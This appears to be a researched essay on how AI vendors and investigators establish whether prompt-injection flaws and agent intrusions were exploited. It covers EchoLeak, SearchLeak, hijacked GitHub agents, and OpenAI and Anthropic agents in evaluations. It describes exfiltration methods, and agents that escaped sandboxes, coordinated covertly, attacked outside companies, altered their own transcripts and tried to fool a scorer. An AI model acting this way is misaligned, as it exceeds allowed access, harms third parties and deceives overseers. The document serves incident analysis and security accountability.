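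An EchoLeak attack could have left traces in several places. Attacks of this kind put the stolen data into the web address of a link to the attacker's server (Willison, 2025). The attacker's email would be in the victim's mailbox, the link would be in Copilot's reply, and some network would have carried the request to the attacker's server. Customers could have searched their old mail and chats for these signs, but Microsoft told them they didn't need to do anything. Copilot's audit log was unreliable because, until August 2025, it sometimes left out files Copilot had read. Microsoft could see more, but it keeps the text of chats in its customers' mailboxes and may not have felt free to read them.

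### SearchLeak

Attacks using SearchLeak should have been much easier to search for. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker could send a victim a link to Microsoft's own website, with instructions for Copilot in the part of the address meant for a search query. When the victim clicked, Copilot searched their mail and began a reply containing an image whose address included some of the text it had found. The browser requested the image from Bing before Microsoft's filter could disable it. Bing's servers then requested it from the attacker's server, passing the stolen text to the attacker.

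Microsoft's servers handled both the link and the request to Bing, so Microsoft could have searched its logs for this pattern across all customers, as far back as the logs went. Varonis recommends that security teams monitor for Copilot Search addresses that contain HTML tags or instructions to put data into image addresses. The same search would work on old records, but many customers wouldn't have them, because browsers encrypt web traffic and a company's network equipment can log the full address only if the company decrypts its staff's traffic.

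Microsoft's reported claim was vaguer than its logs might have allowed. The Next Web reported at the time that the company had said it had no evidence of malicious use. ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data*, a news digest, attributes the words "no observed in-the-wild exploitation" to the news site BleepingComputer and Microsoft's advisory. The value of that statement depends on how hard anyone looked for exploitation. Varonis doesn't discuss whether anyone else had used the flaw.

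Microsoft patched its servers in early June 2026, shortly before Varonis published on 15 June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Varonis doesn't say when the flaw appeared, but one part of the attack, putting instructions into a search address, had been public for months. Varonis had already used it against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt, which The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* dates to January 2026. Anyone who read about Reprompt could have tried the same trick on the business version, as Varonis did. They would still have had to find the other two weaknesses, but the prior probability of an attack was probably higher than for a flaw nobody had hinted at.

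### Bounties without advisories

After the security engineer Aonan Guan hijacked their agents, Anthropic, Google and GitHub apparently did not say publicly whether anyone else had exploited the flaws. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent all work in GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically in response to events in a code repository. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* explains that an outsider could make an agent reveal the secret keys available to it by writing instructions in a comment or in the title of a proposed code change.

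Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens, and he confirmed that it could. In November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. GitHub first called his finding a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. The Next Web describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but SecurityWeek reports that it was $1,337. None of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so customers' vulnerability scanners could not flag the flaws.

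Anthropic did change its documentation. Daily AI Bites quotes a warning that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that customers should use it only on trusted code changes. The warning would have helped new customers, but existing customers had little reason to reread the documentation, and wouldn't have learned from it that a researcher had already used the tool to steal keys.

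Meanwhile, some of the evidence was being deleted. Claude's output, including any stolen keys, could appear in a public comment or in the Actions log, which GitHub deletes after 90 days by default. When Guan published his findings in April 2026, customers with the default setting had logs going back only to January, although Anthropic had known of the flaw since October.

Comments usually last longer, and anyone can read them in a public repository. Outside researchers therefore didn't need the vendors' help to search for comments in which these agents had posted keys. Nobody seems to have published such a search. It would have missed private repositories and deleted comments, but it could have found real victims. Those victims would then have had to check how the thief used the keys, because the agent's records wouldn't show that.

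It is also hard to say when these flaws were fixed. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had only added cautionary instructions to its agent's prompt. Anthropic had blocked one command, he said, and he expected the attack to work again in principle with different wording. GitHub classified the problem as a known limitation of its product's architecture. A company that searches for signs of compromise only up to the date of such a partial fix may miss later attacks.

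### Two later flaws, in OpenAI's log viewer and Claude's web tool

A flaw in OpenAI's log viewer could allow a blocked attack to succeed when a developer investigated it. Developers use the viewer to read conversations between their apps and OpenAI's models. In a demonstration in PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, hidden instructions in a web source made the model write a reply containing an image whose URL included a customer's private data. The app blocked the reply and flagged it for review. When a developer opened the flagged conversation, the viewer loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker.

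PromptArmor reported this flaw on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which screens such reports for OpenAI. PromptArmor answered several questions, but its report was closed as "Not applicable" on 4 December. OpenAI hadn't seen the report, and reopened it only after PromptArmor published its findings on 22 January 2026, 66 days after first reporting the flaw. Until then, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it wasn't aware of the flaw or of any attacks. A vendor's statement that it is "not aware" of attacks is therefore weak evidence unless reports reach somebody at the vendor who can assess them.

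The saved conversations would still contain the image addresses, so developers could look for addresses that point to unfamiliar sites. But they would have to export the text first, because opening conversations in the unpatched viewer could leak more data.

In July, Willison (2026) described an attack on the tool that Claude uses to read web pages. A malicious page contained instructions for Claude to find a user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The researchers recovered the user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude followed. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally and paid no bounty. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

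This attack leaves a distinctive series of web requests in the agent's transcript. But an investigator who visited the page to confirm the attack might see nothing wrong, because the researchers showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Anthropic had found the flaw before the outside report, so customers would need both dates to know how long the company had been aware of the risk.

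The table compares the five cases. "None known" means that no check by an outsider has become public.

| Flaw | Vendor's claim about exploitation | Known open period | Records that could show an attack | Published search method | Independent check for past attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft: fixed "before our customers were impacted" | At least January to May 2025 | Victim's mail, Copilot's replies, outgoing web requests | None in Microsoft's statement | None known |
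| SearchLeak | Microsoft, as the press reported it: no evidence of malicious use | Until early June 2026; start unknown | Microsoft's web and Bing logs, users' browser histories | Yes, from Varonis, for monitoring | None known |
| GitHub agents | None known | For Claude, from October 2025 or earlier; fixes only partial | Comments, Actions logs, records of how keys were used | None known | None known |
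| OpenAI's log viewer | None known | At least 17 November 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Saved conversations, web requests from developers' computers | None known | None known |
| Claude's web tool | None known; Anthropic said it had already found the flaw | Until about July 2026; start unknown | Claude's tool calls | None known | None known |

### The vendors' case for saying little

Vendors have good reasons for some of this brevity. For a flaw like SearchLeak, the most useful logs are on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can search them for all its customers. If Microsoft had asked every Copilot customer to investigate, most would probably have spent time and money and found nothing.

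A flaw that few people know about is also unlikely to have been used. Goldman reports that Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functions, and that Aim kept EchoLeak secret until Microsoft had fully fixed it. If these facts justify a prior of about 1% that a particular customer was compromised, Microsoft's assurance was probably true for most customers even if nobody searched. But the main reason to believe the assurance is that the attack was difficult and secret, which a customer could have worked out without it.

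That reasoning is weaker if other people tend to find the same flaws independently, as happened in two of the cases. Anthropic said it had found the Claude flaw before the outside researchers reported it, and two people separately found the gap in Copilot's audit log, about a year apart. AI may also make flaws easier to find. In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software built on MCP, the standard for connecting agents to other services. One of the firm's founders told Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, that he was concerned by how effective AI was at finding such flaws. The three months that Aim's researchers needed might therefore be a poor guide to how well secrecy protects a flaw today.

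Vendors also worry about helping attackers, which is a strong argument against publishing details before a fix exists. Alt Security says that many of the flaws it reported privately still have no fix, and publishing the signs of an attack on them could show criminals how to carry one out. The argument is much weaker once the finder has published the details. Varonis printed the full text of its malicious prompt, so Microsoft would have revealed little by explaining which of its logs it had searched for similar prompts.

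The Next Web points out that no established framework exists for disclosing prompt injection flaws, which result from how a model behaves rather than from a single error in the code. This helps explain why the three companies assigned no CVE numbers, but they could have warned customers without them.

### How the statements rank

Microsoft's EchoLeak statement is worded as the strongest claim, that no compromise happened, but Microsoft published only enough support for the weakest. A flat denial is still some evidence, since companies can face penalties for misleading statements and lawyers presumably check the wording. But customers can't use it to estimate how likely Microsoft was to detect a compromise if one had happened.

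The statement that there was "no evidence of malicious use" of SearchLeak is a weaker claim and easier to defend. Microsoft might have been able to go much further. If its logs covered the whole period and contained the full addresses, it could have said that no request in those months matched the attack, and reported how many planted test requests the search had found. That would come close to claiming that one particular attack did not happen on one particular system, though it would not cover variants that the search didn't recognise.

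A bounty shows that the company accepted a report about a flaw, but it provides no assurance about past attacks. Customers of the GitHub agents didn't receive even a weak assurance that no attack had already happened.

### Who noticed the attacks that did happen

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce databases of hundreds of companies. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but this turned out to be wrong. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

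Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims. It said that the intruder got into its Salesforce database on 12 August, and that Salesforce and Salesloft told it about the breach on 23 August. The intruder had deleted the job used to export the data, but enough logs survived for Cloudflare to reconstruct the theft. Investigators later found that the attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. Reading Drift's conversations would not have revealed the thefts, because the thieves used Drift's tokens directly.

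In September 2025, the security firm Koi discovered a malicious change in postmark-mcp, a software package that let agents send email. Fifteen versions had worked normally. The next one, released on 17 September, sent a blind copy of each email to an outside address. Koi noticed about a week later because its software had flagged a change in the package's behaviour. An agent's transcript would have shown an ordinary request to send an email, but the mail service's records could have shown the extra recipient.

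Attackers have also exploited the kind of weakness that Guan found. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got another agent, OpenClaw, without asking for it. Eight days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had described how instructions in the title of a GitHub issue could hijack Cline's automated assistant and expose such tokens. In this case, anyone could find evidence of the compromise by inspecting the package's installation script.

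The Next Web describes a purchasing agent that approved $5 million in fraudulent orders after attackers changed its memory, before anyone noticed. The account doesn't name the company or give the date, so outsiders can't check who eventually noticed or how.

### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

Victims rarely get to compare their logs with the intruder's own account. Anthropic had that chance in October 2026, when the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through business software from other companies, not through Claude. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack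 messages about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the AI startup Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. The fullest account of its response is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post. Anthropic said the systems held some business contact details and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, its AI code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum.

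Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so a dramatic break-in is good publicity. Anthropic was less than a month from selling shares to the public for the first time. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request. He concluded that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. He based this on the intruder's report and did not check Anthropic's logs.

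The companies could settle much of the dispute by each giving an independent reviewer a list of the actions in its records. If Cathedral's list had 100 actions, Anthropic's had 80, and 60 were on both, Anthropic would have recorded 60% of the actions that Cathedral listed, and Cathedral would have disclosed 75% of those that Anthropic recorded. If the lists were independent, the total number of actions would be about 100 × 80 / 60, or 133. Since 120 actions would be on at least one list, about 13 would be on neither. The true number could be higher, because conspicuous actions are more likely to be on both lists.

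Such a comparison would also help test an Anthropic spokesperson's claim, reported by Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, that the company had "no evidence that anyone exploited these vulnerabilities outside of Cathedral". The spokesperson also said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic had shut off access the same day. The attack was therefore close to an unannounced test of the monitoring.

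That is better evidence than most vendors have offered, but one detected intrusion rules out, at 95% confidence, only the possibility that the monitoring catches fewer than 5% of intrusions. Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the company's suppliers, and a quieter intruder might have been harder to notice. But Anthropic now knows exactly which routes Cathedral used, so searching its old logs for them could be much more sensitive than its live monitoring was. The period such a search covered and the records it used are not public, and some of the relevant logs may belong to the software suppliers, whom Cathedral has not named.

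## How OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the same intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated opposite ends of the same intrusion. Unlike Anthropic and Cathedral, which agreed on which break-in they were disputing, they did not at first know that their investigations were connected.

The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got out through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. From 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026),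 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used Artifactory as an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

### What each company knew, and when

The table combines OpenAI's technical report of 26 August with Hugging Face's public statements.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
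|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | No known alert, though agents write to its site with users' leaked access tokens |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue | No known alert |
| 5 July | Responders find that somebody has taken over Artifactory, and shut it down | No known alert |
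| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | No known alert |
| 11–13 July | No known alert | Agents enter on 11 July; staff cut them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Learns of the intrusion from Hugging Face's notice | Discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Receives OpenAI's enquiry |
| 19 July | An alert leads to another ExploitGym run, and staff begin stopping the tests | Still investigating |
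| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and makes contact | Confirms that records on both sides match |
| 21 July | Says publicly that its models were responsible | Still investigating |

Hugging Face cut the agents off within about 58 hours after they first extracted secrets from its production systems. This was fast compared with the median dwell time of 14 days that Mandiant reports. But in those hours the agents ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

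Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the notice of 16 July, credits the discovery to a language model that sorts security alerts and to the correlation of several signals. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company later said that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. Most of the intrusion also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

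OpenAI took nine days from the agents' entry into Hugging Face to realise that they were its own.

### The warnings OpenAI had before the attack

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, an OpenAI monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network for services it could reach, as intruders often do. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also saw the agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

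Heavy agent activity then brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC the agents reached the internet again.

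OpenAI's responders had records of this activity but did not recognise how serious it was. Their mistake in June is understandable. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so some signs of hacking are normal during a run, and a network scan alone was weak evidence that anything had gone wrong. The message board was harder to explain as part of the test, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders of incident response still did not know it existed or understand its significance. The on-call responders had first noticed it more than a week earlier.

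OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging the monitor on an incident it has already studied closely. An extra alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the new monitor.

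### The records that connected the two investigations

By 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but it didn't know which model had carried them out. The agents had worked from a server that belonged to neither company and passed commands through public websites. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask about its own data, OpenAI had no evidence that its agents had attacked anyone.

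The alert of 19 July came from a monitoring tool that detected unusual use of internal accounts by agents that had broken further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. This alert did not concern Hugging Face either, and OpenAI says the activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But while investigating it, responders found that the agents had kept files in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and that some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials.

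OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI learned from the reply that it had been responsible for the attack. Three records matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
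- So did the same account at Organization 1.

The credentials were probably the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. Hugging Face had begun replacing secrets as a precaution, so a replaced credential had not necessarily been stolen. Some of the credentials the agents used were also already public, so another intruder could have found them. OpenAI says only that the credentials made a connection possible. The network name and the storage account were much stronger evidence, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use either.

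Neither company could have made the match from its own records alone. The match also depended on luck, since OpenAI found the storage account only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

Hugging Face could perhaps have shortened the search by including the network name and the storage account in its notice, if it had found them by then, because OpenAI would have recognised its own server. But publishing such details during an investigation can warn an intruder to move elsewhere. Sharing them privately with major customers would have carried less risk, and Hugging Face could have done so when OpenAI enquired on 17 July.

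### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

Hugging Face relied on evidence from outside its own systems to reconstruct the intrusion. The agents had operated from an external code sandbox, on a server that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's explanation of how it matched those logs with records from its own platform.

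Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the incident, counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. According to noze's daily breakdown, 4,914 of the actions (28%) took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered the production systems. Hugging Face's own logs would presumably have shown little of this activity. If the agents had erased the logs at their base, the company would have lost much of the record of how the attack began.

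There were too many actions to read by hand, so Hugging Face used AI agents to assemble the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried Anthropic's Claude models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days.

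The agents had encrypted much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets that Hugging Face found after reproducing the agents' encryption key. The other 75% were also in the logs, but the scan couldn't read them. A company that stopped after the simple scan might have reported that 25% as the full loss and left the other credentials working.

AI readers can also report findings that the records don't support, as Yun and colleagues showed with their banking agents. Matching the agents' log with Hugging Face's platform logs is therefore important. If a command appears in the agents' log and its effect appears in Hugging Face's, a person can check the finding without relying on GLM-5.2's judgement.

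The count covers only actions that Hugging Face could recover. Without an independent list, nobody can say what share of the total that was.

### Which early statements held

Hugging Face published its full technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. The table compares the first notice with what Hugging Face and OpenAI reported later.

| Hugging Face's notice of 16 July | Later accounts | Did it hold? |
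|---|---|---|
| The intruder reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials | It also reached five customer datasets, an internal database, production clusters and source code | No, it was too narrow |
| The company was still checking for effects on customers and partners | Besides the five datasets, the intruder read records of searches on the dataset server | Yes, and the company later gave an answer |
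| There was no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps | Hugging Face reports no other effects on these; OpenAI says its agents used public datasets to pass commands and store stolen data | Mostly, depending on what counts as tampering |
| Published packages and container images were clean | They matched their expected fingerprints, but the intruder had gained write access to source code | Yes, as worded |
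| The attacker's model was unknown | The agents ran on OpenAI models | Yes, at the time |

The notice's statement about published software remained correct because it covered only what reached users. OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private Hugging Face repository, proposed a change to the code and triggered the repository's automated tests, but nobody merged or released the change. The statement did not mean that the agents had never altered any source code.

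Hugging Face later reported finding no bulk extraction from its database in the reviewed logs. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that this doesn't mean no data left. OpenAI reports that the agents also took a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

The technical timeline needed corrections. The original wording blurred the difference between the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, and the two and a half days inside Hugging Face. The company also clarified that the agents had compromised a customer's server on Modal, not Modal's own platform. On 30 July, it stopped describing the five customer datasets as answer keys and said instead that their names and files suggested a connection to the benchmark. These dated corrections make the account more credible because readers can see which claims changed and when.

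Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. A log of the agents' actions at Hugging Face could support either explanation.

### What would support OpenAI's denials

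OpenAI's report contains several "no evidence that" findings. The most specific is about a container image, a packaged copy of software that a machine can download and run. On or after 9 July, agents got Artifactory to store an image of their own under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload (a program or test run) had downloaded or executed the false image.

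This is a claim about one action on one system, so the right records could make it nearly certain. OpenAI would need:

- a log of every request for the trusted image, from the substitution until staff removed the false one
- the fingerprint of every image that the machines in the test environment started in that period
- a full list of those machines and workloads, to show that none was missing
- a reason to believe that the agents hadn't altered any of these records

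OpenAI doesn't say which of these records it checked.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. On 13 July, the agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory, so its own request log is weak evidence. On 19 July, they gained full control of a machine and its cluster. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This doesn't mean they changed the logs, but OpenAI would have to rely on copies the agents couldn't reach.

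OpenAI also says it has no evidence that its agents' activity on Hugging Face in May was connected to the July intrusion. In May, agents in an unrelated research run found six leaked user tokens and used them to write to Hugging Face's site. Investigators could test for a direct connection by comparing the tokens, accounts and files from the two months. An indirect connection is harder to exclude. OpenAI says the main model behind the July attack was in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and that its training reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents.

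On 28 July, OpenAI said it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face compromise, but it disclosed smaller incidents in the same update. According to Forlini, OpenAI's agents had accessed four accounts on four outside services.

Even the known start date has moved earlier. The timeline that Willison compiled from OpenAI's conference talk on 5 August begins on 7 May. The report three weeks later dates the first known case to 20 April, when agents wrote a file to Artifactory. OpenAI may find earlier cases, since it has gone on to search millions of past runs for similar behaviour. The incident also prompted Anthropic to search its own past runs.

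The broader claim that the incident did not affect customer data needs more support than the claim about the image. OpenAI would have to establish what each of the 956 secrets gave access to and whether anyone had used it. The separation between its research and customer systems makes that claim plausible, but the agents had already crossed several boundaries that OpenAI had expected to hold.

### The METR and Redwood review

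OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

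To check how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript step that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many of those transcripts had gaps, so they captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, the 90% figure could be off by about six percentage points either way. Even so, it is a direct measurement of coverage, and none of the vendors' statements about exploitation in Copilot or the GitHub agents included one.

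The measurement covers only the main message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the larger set of transcripts came from a search for the board's name. An agent that attacked another company without using the board could be missing from both the transcripts and the test of their completeness. The review is therefore good evidence of how the known attackers behaved, but very little evidence of whether there were others.

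The saved records weren't fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. The researchers found small alterations that were easy to spot, but they can't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These logs may be different records from the transcripts, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain how the two are related.

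### Relying on AI readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers couldn't read them all. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The reading agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers spot-checked this analysis but had to take much of it on trust.

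They found serious mistakes. One reader left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, much as Anthropic's offline monitor had accepted Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation.

In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a misleading description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers then asked a second reader, using the same model, to review the case. It made the account worse by suggesting that the first reader might have overstated the problem, given that other agents on the message board had approved the change.

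Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. They saw no specific case of deliberate deception by the readers, but they can't exclude it. They also say the review would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI help. Their main conclusions probably don't depend on any one mistake, because the researchers could check important passages against the original messages and transcripts. Rates and categories from AI classification deserve less confidence.

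### How independent was the review?

OpenAI set the period that the review covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That left out the first message boards in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of its investigation. The review therefore can't confirm when OpenAI first had enough information to act, or OpenAI's findings about the substituted image.

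The researchers depended on OpenAI for their data and couldn't search its systems directly. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers corrected it and changed its structure, emphasis and tone.

METR took no payment, but its researchers used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They used the models to analyse OpenAI's own data, so this seems a smaller threat to their independence than METR's need to stay on good terms with AI companies. The researchers themselves write that they knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions.

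There are also reasons to trust the review. OpenAI twice invited the researchers back and supplied more data when they identified gaps. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also did not simply adopt OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt the company gave the agents. The review partly fills this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one intended flaw in its target, and that the agents therefore had good reason to know attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

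OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. CrowdStrike's work could cover the forensic questions that METR and Redwood left out, but outsiders know of it only through OpenAI's description.

### Evidence that stayed public for two months

Another group was able to investigate without either company's permission. On 11 September, the founders of the startup Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking into this, they found shortened web links that agents had used to store pieces of code. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which they published with other researchers on 25 September, describes more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that they reassembled from the links.

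Hugging Face knew that the agents used link shorteners but did not know about this list of links. It told the group that the code duplicated material it already had. If a careful comparison confirms this, the match is good evidence that Hugging Face's reconstruction was thorough, because the group had collected its sample independently. But the sample covers only one of the agents' channels, and Hugging Face had its reputation at stake when it judged the match.

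The links had been public for more than two months, and some contained keys to Hugging Face's systems that worked until the company revoked them in July. A stranger who found a key before then could have used it without appearing in any OpenAI transcript or in the logs from the agents' base. To rule this out, Hugging Face would have to account for every use of each leaked key from when it was published until it was revoked.

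## How Anthropic searched its past runs and what the first search missed

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It was checking whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that were meant to be offline. This is probably the best-documented search any company has made of its own agents' past runs, partly because Anthropic later published what the search had missed.

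### The July search

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments, some of the machines did have access, and neither company knew.

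*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The table also includes a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later.

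| Model | Runs | What Claude did | Where Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | July search |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | July search |
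| An internal research model | 1 | Lost its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's system before stopping | July search |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Transcripts that the July search left out |

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

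Anthropic had the transcripts all along but had not read most of them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts after the fact. The paper doesn't give the sample's size. A random 10% sample would have had a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven runs in the table and a 10% chance of including any particular one.

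### How the search missed a fourth incident

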